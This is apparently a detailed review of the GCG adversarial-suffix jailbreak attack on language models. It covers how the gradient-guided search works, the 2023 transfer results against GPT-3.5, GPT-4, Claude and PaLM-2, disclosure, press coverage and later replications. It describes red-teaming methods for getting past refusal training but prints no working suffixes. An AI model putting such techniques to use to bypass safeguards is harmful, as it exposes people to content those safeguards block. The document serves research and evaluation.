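In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that a universal run with the same four models and 25 requests of their own choosing took over 80 seconds per step on two 80 GB A100 GPUs, and about 12 hours for 500 steps. A run for one request takes far less computation, so this figure doesn't apply to every GCG suffix. Once all 25 requests are included, each candidate in a universal run needs 100 loss measurements, one for each pairing of request and model. At B = 512, that is 51,200 measurements per step, compared with 512 for one request and one model.

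The total computation also depends on how many requests the attacker has. Searching separately for each of 500 requests takes 500 runs, while a universal suffix, once found, can be reused without another search.

### Where the search can go wrong

In the teapot example, the search can get stuck at a local minimum. From "kettle !", the best single swap leads to "kettle please", with a loss of 2.8. Every single swap from there increases the loss, as you can see in the "kettle" row and the "please" column. But "please spout" has a loss of 0.7, which gives the target a probability of about one half. To get there directly, the search would have to change both tokens at once. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there may be very many such local minima.

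GCG can escape a local minimum by accident, because the published algorithm takes the best candidate in each sample without checking that it beats the current suffix. From "kettle please", it might move to "kettle spout", where the loss is 3.3, and then reach "please spout" with a single swap. If the sample misses that swap, the search may go back to "kettle please". Because the loss can rise between steps, the last suffix may not be the best. Gray Swan AI's code records the loss at every step and returns the best string found.

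Tan, in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested a version of GCG with simulated annealing, which accepts some worse moves so that the search can leave local minima. Tan also found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models and attributed this to their more complex, less convex loss, which would give the search more local minima to get stuck in. The evidence for that explanation is thin because the models compared, Qwen2.5-0.5B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, come from three different developers and differ in much more than size.

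Two runs that differ only in their random seed can also end with quite different suffixes, because the seed determines which candidates they test. If the first sample in the teapot example had missed "kettle" in the first position, GCG would have chosen "! spout" at 4.9, which looks like a worse start but is only one swap away from "please spout".

Implementations differ in how they draw the sample. The original algorithm picks positions at random, while the HarmBench code that Geisler and colleagues describe cycles through them in order, giving each of 20 positions 25 or 26 of the 512 candidates. Random draws give each position the same number on average, but the number typically varies by about five either way. This difference is unlikely to matter much, but it means the same seed won't reproduce the same run in different software.

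GCG optimises a sequence of tokens, but that sequence can change when it is converted to text and tokenized again. For example, if the search places the token "tea" next to the token "pot", the tokenizer may encode the resulting text, "teapot", as a single token. The model then receives a shorter suffix than the one GCG optimised, and the loss may be much higher. An experimenter with the model's weights can avoid this by feeding in the tokens directly, but someone typing into a chat window can't.

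GCG implementations deal with this by converting each candidate to text and back to tokens, then discarding any that change. The version that Geisler and colleagues describe makes an exception if every candidate would fail the check. Gray Swan AI's code has the filter on by default. The filter can leave fewer than 512 candidates to test. Both implementations also exclude tokens with non-ASCII characters by default, so there are somewhat fewer than 640,000 possible swaps.

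The check covers only the source model's tokenizer. A target model with a different tokenizer will usually split the same characters into different tokens with different embeddings, and GCG never calculated a loss for those tokens.

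## What did the 2023 paper report?

Zou and colleagues tested GCG first on the open models whose gradients it had used, and then on models it had not used. GCG did very well on the first group, with one odd result on Llama 2. On the second group, its best success rates ranged from 87% of requests on GPT-3.5 to 2% on Claude 2, and the high rates depended on giving the attack several attempts.

### AdvBench and what counted as success

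AdvBench, the test set built for the paper, has two parts. The first contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and misinformation, which are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. The second contains 500 harmful requests on similar themes, worded as instructions.

A language model wrote most of the strings and requests. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an "uncensored" version of Vicuna and asked it for ten more. This is an easy way to get 500 requests, and it probably explains much of the repetition that Meade and colleagues later complained about.

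An attack that targets a harmful string succeeds only if the model outputs that string exactly. This is the least ambiguous measurement in the paper because nobody has to judge the reply.

For requests, success means that the model makes "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior", even if its answer is wrong. Zou and colleagues note that models vary in their ability to give accurate instructions, and that deciding whether a reply is a refusal or an evasion may take human judgement. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, one of the paper's authors, Kolter (2023), used a suffix to make ChatGPT write a tutorial it normally refused to write, then admitted having no idea whether the instructions were right. The success rate measures how often a model stops refusing, and an attacker who wants working instructions would succeed less often.

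### Results on the source models

The white-box tests used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat with each model's default chat template. The researchers ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and each of the first 100 requests. They then searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They compared GCG with three of the older methods, and all four used 20 adversarial tokens and ran for 500 steps. The table gives success rates in per cent.

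| Source model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests | One suffix, 25 requests used in search | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
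| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, did about as well as GCG on requests to Vicuna, so it could break the model's refusals when given the right target response and enough computing time. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported an 8% success rate on Vicuna, but their task was harder because a model is less likely to produce a toxic phrase in a harmless conversation than to agree to help with a request.

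GCG's advantage is clearest on exact strings, where it beat AutoPrompt by 88% to 25% on Vicuna and by 57% to 3% on Llama 2. It is also clear for the universal suffix on Llama 2. GCG's lead of 56% to 45% on single requests to Llama 2 is less convincing, because with 100 requests per method, an 11-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The paper describes the 56% as success on "a vast majority of instances", which overstates the result.

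PEZ and GBDA almost never worked, but they also used less computation than GCG. Each ran 16 parallel searches for 500 steps, or 8,000 forward and backward passes, while GCG made 256,000 forward passes. More time might have helped them a little, but on exact strings their final losses on Vicuna were 2.3 and 2.9, far above GCG's 0.1.

The white-box results don't include a success rate without a suffix, so they don't directly show how much GCG added. But Llama 2 refused nearly every request with a suffix from PEZ or GBDA, so very little of GCG's 84% success rate can have come from requests that Llama 2 would have answered anyway.

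On Llama 2, one suffix shared between 25 requests worked on 84% of requests outside that set, while suffixes each tailored to a single request worked 56% of the time. This is odd, because making one suffix work on many requests should be harder. AutoPrompt's results follow the expected pattern, with 35% for the shared suffix and 45% for the tailored ones.

The two GCG figures may differ because they measure different things. The 56% covers 100 separate searches, and every search that got stuck counts as a failure. The 84% comes from one search, which may have ended with an unusually good suffix. Adding the requests gradually may also have guided that search towards a more robust suffix. Either way, the 84% supports the paper's conclusion that universal suffixes exist for Llama 2, but it is almost no evidence of how often GCG finds one. Later reproductions are better evidence of that.

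### Results on other models

Zou and colleagues tested transfer with the suffixes from their three multi-model runs, two on Vicuna models alone and one on Vicuna and Guanaco models. The suffixes worked on close to 100% of the 388 test requests on several open models not used in the search, but much less often on ChatGLM-6B.

One of the near-perfect results, on Pythia-12B, isn't evidence for GCG, because telling the model to start its reply with "Sure here's" worked just as well. This is unsurprising, since Pythia has no refusal training. The plotted rates for open models are the highest among the three suffixes according to the paper's text, but the average according to its caption. If they are the highest, a typical suffix did worse than the chart suggests.

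The commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Instant (labelled Claude 1) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" instruction | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
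| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any success among four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

These rates show that the strings transferred to closed models. GPT-4 complied with about 134 of 388 requests when the researchers added a string found with another developer's open model, compared with 31 when they sent the requests alone. But several choices affect how large the effect looks.

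The third row gives the result for the better of two suffixes, and finding the better one required trying both on the commercial model. If the two were equally good, picking the winner would add only a point or two through luck, but the other suffix could have done far worse, and the paper doesn't give its rate.

GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the plain requests, more than four times the rate for GPT-3.5. With the Vicuna suffix, the two models had nearly the same compliance rate, so the suffix added less on GPT-4 (26.5 percentage points) than on GPT-3.5 (32.5). The short "Sure, here's" instruction, which requires no search, raised GPT-4's rate to 13.1%, still 21.4 points below its rate with the optimised suffix.

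PaLM-2 had more chances to produce a harmful reply than the other models. Zou and colleagues took one reply per prompt from the OpenAI and Anthropic models, with randomness turned off. For PaLM-2, they kept the default random settings, because these made harmful replies more likely, and counted a success if any of eight replies complied. With the Vicuna suffix, 31.7% of requests to PaLM-2 produced at least one harmful reply. The share of individual replies that were harmful could be anywhere from 4.0%, if each of those requests produced only one, to 31.7%, if all eight were harmful. In the last row, PaLM-2 gave up to 32 replies per request.

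PaLM-2 never complied with a plain request, though. If the researchers applied the eight-reply rule to those requests too, the suffixes must have had an effect that repeated sampling alone did not.

The effect of adding Guanaco to the search is unclear. The success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Only one suffix came from the search with Guanaco, so the rise could be due to Guanaco or to a lucky run.

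Joining the three suffixes into one long string raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and asked the user to clarify.

### How much did extra attempts help?

The paper's best-known success rates come from the last row, where a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes works. The four are three short suffixes and the long string made by joining them. This is a reasonable way to model an attacker, who can easily paste in four strings, but a poor guide to how well any one suffix works.

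For GPT-4, the table gives rates for three of the four: 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If each suffix's success on a request were independent of the others', the chance that at least one would work is

1 − (1 − 0.345)(1 − 0.291)(1 − 0.242) = 1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758 ≈ 0.65

The observed rate was 46.9%, well below the expected 65%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Including the fourth suffix, the weaker of the two from Vicuna, would widen the gap, because any successes it had would raise the expected figure. The other three would have reached 34.5% together if their successes had overlapped completely and 87.8% if they had not overlapped at all.

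The same calculation for the other models, leaving out Claude 2 because its rates are so low, gives:

| Model | Expected from three independent suffixes | Observed with four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 64.8% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 62.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 62.6% | 66.0% |

PaLM-2 is the exception. Its 66.0% is what independent suffixes would give if the fourth one worked about 9% of the time.

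An overlap like GPT-4's would arise if some requests were much harder than others. Suppose GPT-4 always refused half of the requests, and each suffix had a 60% chance of working on any of the rest. Each suffix would then succeed on 30% of all requests, and at least one of three would succeed on 46.8%, almost exactly the observed rate. Other explanations would fit too. If something like this is right, though, twenty more suffixes of the same kind would help an attacker very little, because the first three would already work on nearly all the requests that any of them could unlock.

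Rewording a request may make it more likely to work than adding suffixes does. One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, for example by asking for a "tutorial" instead of "instructions". Nearly all then worked. The paper doesn't report how the reworded requests did without a suffix, so it isn't clear how much the suffix contributed.

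### Conflicting headline figures

Some success rates in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The introduction gives rates of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. The overview of the results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. A later summary gives a rate of over 50% for models such as GPT-4, although the paragraph just before it gives the GPT-4 rate as "near 50%".

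The most likely explanation is that some numbers were left over from an earlier draft or round of scoring. The difference is trivial for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 it amounts to 26 requests, and only the higher figure puts the attack's success rate above half. Schneier (2023) repeated that figure, 53.6%, in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, a post on a widely read security blog. The table is the better source because it lists each rate beside its baseline and shows how the researchers combined the suffixes.

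A caption near the start of the paper misleadingly describes "a single adversarial prompt" that consistently gets past ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. The full transcripts in the appendix show different suffixes for ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. In the Claude 2 example, a person also had to play a word game with the chatbot first, substituting other words for key terms in the request. With the suffixes alone, Claude 2 complied with 8 of 388 requests.

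### The caveats in the paper

Zou and colleagues cautioned that GPT-3.5 may have been so vulnerable because of how Vicuna was trained. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. The high rate on GPT-3.5 may therefore not be typical of commercial chatbots.

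GPT-4 resisted more often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 resisted nearly always. This could mean that safety training was improving, or equally that Vicuna was a poor stand-in for those models. Zou and colleagues proposed building models similar to Claude and GPT-4 and optimising suffixes on those, but left that test to others. They suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was also blocking some requests before they reached the model, although they noted that the filter didn't apply to the API.

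Zou and colleagues picked the suffix from each run that had the lowest loss on the source models. The table also does not show whether these suffixes transferred best, because it has no rates for other suffixes from the same runs.

Distillation can't be the full explanation, because the suffixes also sometimes worked on models from Google and Anthropic. Zou and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar text may share the same weaknesses. In the December talk, Kolter favoured that explanation but called all the proposed explanations hypotheses.

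### Disclosure and the companies' replies

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking an open model from Meta when Zifan Wang, one of the authors, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. It worked, which surprised the team.

Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. When the paper came out on 27 July, Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had learned of the methods earlier that week. The researchers released their code and some of the suffixes but held others back.

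On the project's website, Zou and colleagues defended publishing their work in full. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team could have found them. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, they thought publication would do little extra harm for the time being. They expected some of the published strings to stop working once the companies had seen them.

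The software developer Willison tried one of the published adversarial strings on ChatGPT on the day of release and found that it still worked as described (*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

The companies' public replies were polite and unspecific, and none of the statements Metz quoted disputed the findings. Anthropic told Metz that it was researching ways to block such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was consistently working on robustness. Google said it had built important guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them.

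The Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* that the companies had "taken preliminary measures". Kolter thought these were little more than a filter for the exact string that had appeared in the press, probably because so many people were pasting it in.

Kolter also said that the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a time in the autumn, when it would begin a harmful answer and then retract it. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use. By December a suffix worked again on GPT-3.5, on the first attempt in a live demonstration on stage. Kolter put the usual success rate at about half and said GPT-4 was harder to attack. Claude 1 had become much more robust in the meantime. The table's rates for commercial models therefore apply only to those services as they were in the summer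 of 2023.

### How the press coverage compares with the table

In an article that began on the front of the *Times* business section, Metz wrote that anyone could get past the safety measures and use "any of the leading chatbots" to generate nearly unlimited harmful information. The article gave no success rates and named Claude alongside ChatGPT and Bard as if all three were equally vulnerable, although the attack failed on Claude 2 about 98% of the time.

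Other outlets made similar claims. CBS News did so in its headline, *Pittsburgh researchers warn guardrails on ChatGPT and other chatbots can be easily circumvented*. TechTarget's *Researchers bust ChatGPT guardrails, question gen AI safety* also referred to a "nearly unlimited amount" of harmful content and listed Claude among the chatbots. Popular Science's headline the following week, *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT*, named only Bard and GPT. It avoided suggesting that Claude 2 was easy to break, but it left out Claude 1, on which the attack worked about as often as on GPT-4. "A command" also suggested that one string worked on every chatbot, but the highest success rates came from trying four strings.

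News coverage seems to have changed the meaning of the phrase "nearly unlimited". The project's website says that automation lets people create "a virtually unlimited number of such attacks", which is a claim about how many suffixes a computer can generate. This doesn't mean that they will all work, or that a chatbot will answer any request. The overlap between suffixes on GPT-4 suggests that generating more of them brings diminishing returns.

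Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety overstated the result, as journalists did. Carnegie Mellon's announcement mentions a "high success rate" without giving the figure. The Center for AI Safety called safety controls "almost useless" against the attack and said the suffixes cause "any model's safety controls to fail". The Center's description is fair for Vicuna, roughly fair for GPT-3.5 if the attacker may try four suffixes, and plainly wrong for Claude 2.

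The same newsletter presented the attack as a risk created by Meta's release of Llama 2, and said that one open model could endanger many other systems. The general worry is reasonable, since the search needed open weights. But Zou and colleagues optimised all the suffixes in the transfer table on Vicuna and Guanaco, which other groups had built from the original LLaMA. Llama 2 was only a target in the transfer experiments.

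The coverage correctly reported the most important finding, that strings computed on small open models could sometimes overcome the refusals of much larger closed ones. It was also right that blocking individual strings would not fix the problem. Matt Fredrikson, another co-author, was more measured than most headlines about the immediate danger. He told Carnegie Mellon University that the direct harm from a chatbot producing objectionable text "may not be especially severe" at the moment. He was concerned about future systems that would act without human supervision.

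## Do the white-box success rates replicate?

The white-box success rates mostly replicate for Vicuna. For Llama 2, later studies have usually found lower rates than the 2023 paper did, and rates for newer models range from 1% to 93%. A low rate may mean that the model is harder to attack, or only that the researchers ran a weaker attack or judged success more strictly.

### The closest reproduction

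Meade and colleagues reran the original universal-suffix experiment to check that their code worked, and reported the results in an appendix to their 2024 preprint. They picked 25 AdvBench requests at random, ran three searches on each model with the original settings, and tested each suffix on 100 other requests. They also used the original judge, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The table gives success rates in per cent.

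| Model and requests | Original | Best of three | Mean of three | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, requests used in search | 100 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 13.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, new requests | 98 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests used in search | 88 | 84.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests | 84 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 19.8 |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 25 or 100, so Meade and colleagues may have scored slightly more or fewer requests than they describe. This hardly affects the comparison.

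The appendix doesn't list the three scores separately, but the mean, maximum and standard deviation are enough to work them out. On the requests used in the Llama 2 search, the best suffix scored 34.6 points above the mean. If the other two scored a and b points away from the mean, then

a + b = −34.6 and 34.6² + a² + b² = 2 × 30.0²

This gives a ≈ −16 and b ≈ −19, so the other two suffixes scored about 34% and 31%. The calculation assumes that the standard deviation divides by n − 1. Dividing by n would put one Vicuna suffix above the stated maximum. On new requests, the three Llama 2 suffixes scored about 60%, 33% and 21%. The Vicuna suffixes scored about 96%, 96% and 73% on the requests used in the search, and 93%, 81% and 53% on new ones.

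One could argue from the best run that the Llama 2 result replicates. In the 2023 paper, GCG found a suffix that gets Llama 2 to comply with most requests. One of only three replication attempts found another, with a success rate within four percentage points of the original on the requests used in the search. On this argument, the claim is that such suffixes exist, so the two worse runs don't count against it.

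One argument that the result doesn't replicate is that a single GCG run on Llama 2 averaged 38% on new requests in the reproduction, compared with the published 84%. The best of three suffixes still fell 24 points short, even though choosing the best of three favors the reproduction over the original, which ran a single search.

The data suggest that GCG can reach the original success rate but usually doesn't. There are too few runs, however, to show that the original result was a fluke. If success rates were normally distributed across runs, a fourth run would land at least 46 points from the mean of the first three about 18% of the time. That estimate is rough, because success rates can't exceed 100%.

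Meade and colleagues attribute the difference from the original to their random choice of 25 requests, which may explain part of it. But they appear to have used the same 25 requests for all three searches. If so, the gap between 85% and 31% must come from randomness in the search.

The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), leaves this table out. It keeps a different reproduction, in which the researchers optimised three suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco models together and tested them on 388 new requests. On the three source models it reports (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-7B), the best suffix did about as well as in 2023. All three are fine-tuned-only models, so the article shows the close agreement on easy source models but not the much looser agreement on Llama 2.

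GCG still fared better than two rival attacks that don't use gradients. When Meade and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on Vicuna-7B, they got success rates of 33% for BEAST (95% reported) and 47% for AutoDAN (98% reported).

### Five rates for Llama 2

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, collected the GCG success rates that different papers report for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench. The rates are 88% in the original paper, 68%, 43% and 33% in three papers from 2024, and 23.7% in one from 2025. They suggest that GCG's randomness is the likely reason for the spread.

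These five figures probably don't measure the same thing. The 88% is the highest of the original figures for harmful requests on Llama 2, and it comes from testing one universal suffix on the 25 requests used to find it. With a separate suffix for each request, Zou and colleagues reported 56%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis don't say which set-up the other four papers used. Any that searched separately for each request should be compared with 56%. If the 68% came from such a search, it would be higher than the original result.

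The set-up also determines whether chance is a good explanation for differences between reported rates. A universal suffix comes from one search, and the three that Meade and colleagues found had success rates from 31% to 85%, nearly as wide a range as the whole list. A per-request rate combines many separate searches, so luck mostly averages out. With 100 requests, the standard error is at most 5 points. If two per-request studies found 68% and 23.7%, they must have differed in something besides luck, such as the judge or the search settings.

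Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, tested GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat as a baseline for their own attack. GCG succeeded on 38% of requests when each had its own suffix and on 26.68% with a universal suffix. A suffix made for one request is expected to do better than a universal one, as it did here, but the 2023 paper found the reverse. This fits the idea that the original universal suffix was unusually good.

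Li and colleagues judged success with the classifier released with HarmBench, which is stricter than the original judge because it looks for harmful content instead of refusal phrases. Their 38% is therefore not clear evidence of a failure to replicate the original 56%, even though both studies used the first 100 AdvBench requests. They also counted how often the model reproduced the target response exactly, which happened for 54% of the suffixes.

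A reply that opens by agreeing and restating the request will usually pass a check for refusal phrases. These suffixes would therefore probably have scored about 54% or a little more under the original judge, close to the 56% from 2023. At least 16 of the 100 replies must have matched the target without the classifier counting them as harmful. So the search seems to have replicated well, and the change of judge probably accounts for most of the gap.

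The lowest figure on the list is harder to accept as a fair measure of GCG on Llama 2. Ciosek and colleagues got 17.2% on HarmBench requests with a search of only 25 steps, and a full search should raise that by more than a few points. The comparison is loose, though, because the requests were different.

### The same attack on different models

It is easier to tell whether models differ in robustness when one team attacks several of them in the same way. Meade and colleagues did this in the main experiments of their journal article, using the same 25 requests for every model. They chose a less repetitive set of requests this time and let each search run for up to 24 hours. The searches averaged about 1,730 steps, more than three times the original number. Llama Guard, a classifier, labeled the replies as harmful or harmless.

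After 100 steps, the suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling had a ΔASR of zero, while those for the fine-tuned-only models in the same comparison had reached 40 points or more. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, two of the three searches found no suffix that produced a harmful answer. The mean ΔASR across the three searches was 4 points, so the third suffix must have worked on 3 of the 25 requests.

These low rates are good evidence that the Llama 2 models are robust to GCG, because the same code quickly broke other models. The searches also ran longer than the original ones, so the low rates are not due to a small compute budget. Still, an even longer search might have succeeded, and Meade and colleagues list the searches that failed to converge as a limitation. They add that few attackers would have as much computing power as they used.

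One of the models that broke quickly had been fine-tuned on Llama 2's replies. It refused plain requests almost as reliably as Llama 2, yet GCG reached a high success rate within the first few steps. A model can evidently learn to refuse by imitation without learning to keep refusing when someone adds an adversarial suffix.

Preference optimisation may not explain the robustness. In a controlled test in the same article, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one safety dataset in two ways, by imitation and by direct preference optimisation. GCG broke both versions equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for preference optimisation to work properly. The more robust models also differ from the others in their training data, and people had tested several of them extensively for weaknesses before release. Either difference could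 matter more than the training method.

Most of the suffixes in this study had a ΔASR of about 50 points or less, even on their own source models. The 2023 paper reported rates near 100% on Vicuna, using a judge that only checked for refusals, and those rates are a poor predictor of how well GCG works on an arbitrary open model.

### Newer models

Much of the white-box evidence concerns Vicuna and Llama 2, the two models that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2023. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, did little to broaden this evidence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports GCG results on the benchmark for only these two models, because GCG needs access to a model's weights.

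Tan tested three newer models in 2025 with a smaller search, using 100 candidates per step for 200 steps. That is 20,000 candidates per run, about 8% of the original number. Tan ran each request ten times with different random seeds and reported average rates.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, ran GCG on several models to test a defence. They used the original code and settings, with a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests. Their judge first discards gibberish and refusals, then uses the WildGuard classifier to settle borderline cases. The table gives their results for models without the defence, alongside Tan's.

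| Model | Study | Judge | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tan | Refusal phrases | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tan | GPT-4o | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tan | Refusal phrases | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tan | GPT-4o | 39.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Tan | GPT-4o | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Wertheizer and colleagues | Filters and WildGuard | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wertheizer and colleagues | Filters and WildGuard | 5 |
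| Vicuna-7B | Wertheizer and colleagues | Filters and WildGuard | 5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Wertheizer and colleagues | Filters and WildGuard | 3 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | Wertheizer and colleagues | Filters and WildGuard | 1 |

Tan's small search was enough for the smallest model but may not have been enough for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. A smaller search would lower the success rate most on a harder model, so the test is worth rerunning with the original settings. On a separate set of harmful programming requests, the success rate was 12.3%. The refusal-phrase judge doesn't work on GPT-OSS-20B because the model's reasoning rarely contains the phrases on the list, so there is no figure from that judge.

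Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also ran their own GCG baselines on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. All three models refused more than 93% of requests sent without a suffix. On Llama and Gemma, GCG with a separate suffix for each request did about as well as using no suffix. A universal suffix worked on about 7% of new requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Like Zou and colleagues but unlike Li and colleagues, they found that universal suffixes tended to do better than individual ones. They suggest that a search on a single request may overfit to it.

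Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's version of GCG differed from the original in several ways. The suffix had 10 tokens instead of 20, each position had a shortlist of 2,048 tokens instead of 256, and a search stopped after 100 steps without improvement. They also optimised the universal suffixes on all 25 requests from the start instead of adding them gradually. They acknowledge that stopping early may have reduced their success rates, and they caution against treating their baseline as the best GCG can do.

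The largest model in any of these studies has 20 billion parameters, so the studies provide little evidence about how well GCG would work on much larger open models.

### Weak attack or robust model?

Wertheizer and colleagues attribute the 5% on Llama-3-8B to Meta's safety training, not to how they scored the replies. As evidence, they say that their judge gives rates similar to the original judge's on models where both are available. The 5% on Vicuna-7B is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Zou and colleagues reported 99% on that model with nominally the same settings, and even the worst of Meade and colleagues' universal suffixes worked on about half of new requests.

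A second experiment in the same paper makes it fairly clear that the first one understated GCG's effectiveness. Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG again with Gray Swan AI's implementation, on models with and without their defence, to test whether the defence would survive a direct attack. They kept the number of steps, suffix length, shortlist and number of candidates the same. The defence reduced the success rate by 32 percentage points on both Vicuna and Qwen-1.5-14B, and by 12 on Phi-3.

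A rate can't fall by 32 points unless it starts at 32% or higher. These are therefore minimum rates for the undefended models:

| Undefended model | First experiment (%) | Second experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | at least 32 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 3 | at least 32 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1 | at least 12 |

The models were the same in both experiments, so robustness can't explain the difference. Something about the first set of runs, perhaps the code or the chat template, must have lowered the success rates. Llama-3-8B may still be robust. The defence didn't change GCG's success rate on it, as one would expect if GCG hardly worked even without the defence. But the 5% figure is much weaker evidence of robustness than it would be if the same runs had succeeded against Vicuna.

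Llama-3-8B was not robust to every attack. The defence cut the success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, by 50 percentage points, so PAIR must have worked on at least half of the requests without the defence. If Llama 3's safety training did make it resistant to GCG, the protection was fairly specific to GCG-like strings.

The 77% on Mistral, by contrast, may overstate the suffixes' effect. When Wertheizer and colleagues took suffixes optimised for one request and added them to unrelated requests, Mistral still complied 51.3% of the time, and how well the search had minimised the loss made little difference. They see this as evidence that the suffixes exploit a common weakness inside the model. It could also mean that Mistral's refusals are so weak that a poor suffix, or none, is often enough. ΔASR would help to distinguish these explanations, and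 it might well be far below 77 points.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found an even clearer case of a weak attack by accident while testing a version of GCG that lengthens the suffix one token at a time. On Qwen3-8B, the suffix found with the usual "Sure, here's" target worked on 1 of 100 new requests. They had also mistakenly run the search with a target that began with a full stop followed by "Here is", and that suffix worked on 57%.

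Dotsinski and Eustratiadis attributed the initial 1% result on Qwen3-8B to a failed optimisation, since the loss had stayed unusually high. Seen alone, that result could have been mistaken for high robustness. They also noticed that none of their three models naturally began replies with "Sure", even to harmless questions, so the standard target may be a poor choice for newer models in general. Changing the target also greatly improved the results on Gemma, but made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B.

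Another of their tests helps explain why GCG did so badly on Llama. They skipped the suffix and wrote the target response directly into the start of the model's reply, which anyone running an open model can do. Llama-3.1-8B then answered about three quarters of the harmful requests. Producing the target therefore usually led to a harmful answer, and GCG's problem was that it couldn't find a suffix that made Llama produce it. A better search might find one.

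On Gemma-7B, writing the opening of the response for the model worked for at most 22% of requests, even when a request counted as a success if any of three openings worked. Gemma often began as instructed and then refused. A stronger search for the same target opening would do little against a model that behaves this way.

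## Why do success rates for the same attack differ?

A success rate depends on the attack and the model, but also on who judges the replies, which requests the researchers send, how the model generates its replies and how the researchers combine the results. Several of these choices can each move GCG's rate by more than 25 percentage points.

### The judge

The refusal-phrase check that Zou and colleagues used will pass nonsense, or a cheerful answer to some other question. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that an attacker wants useful information, so a judge should measure how much of it the reply contains. In their method, a language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

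score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

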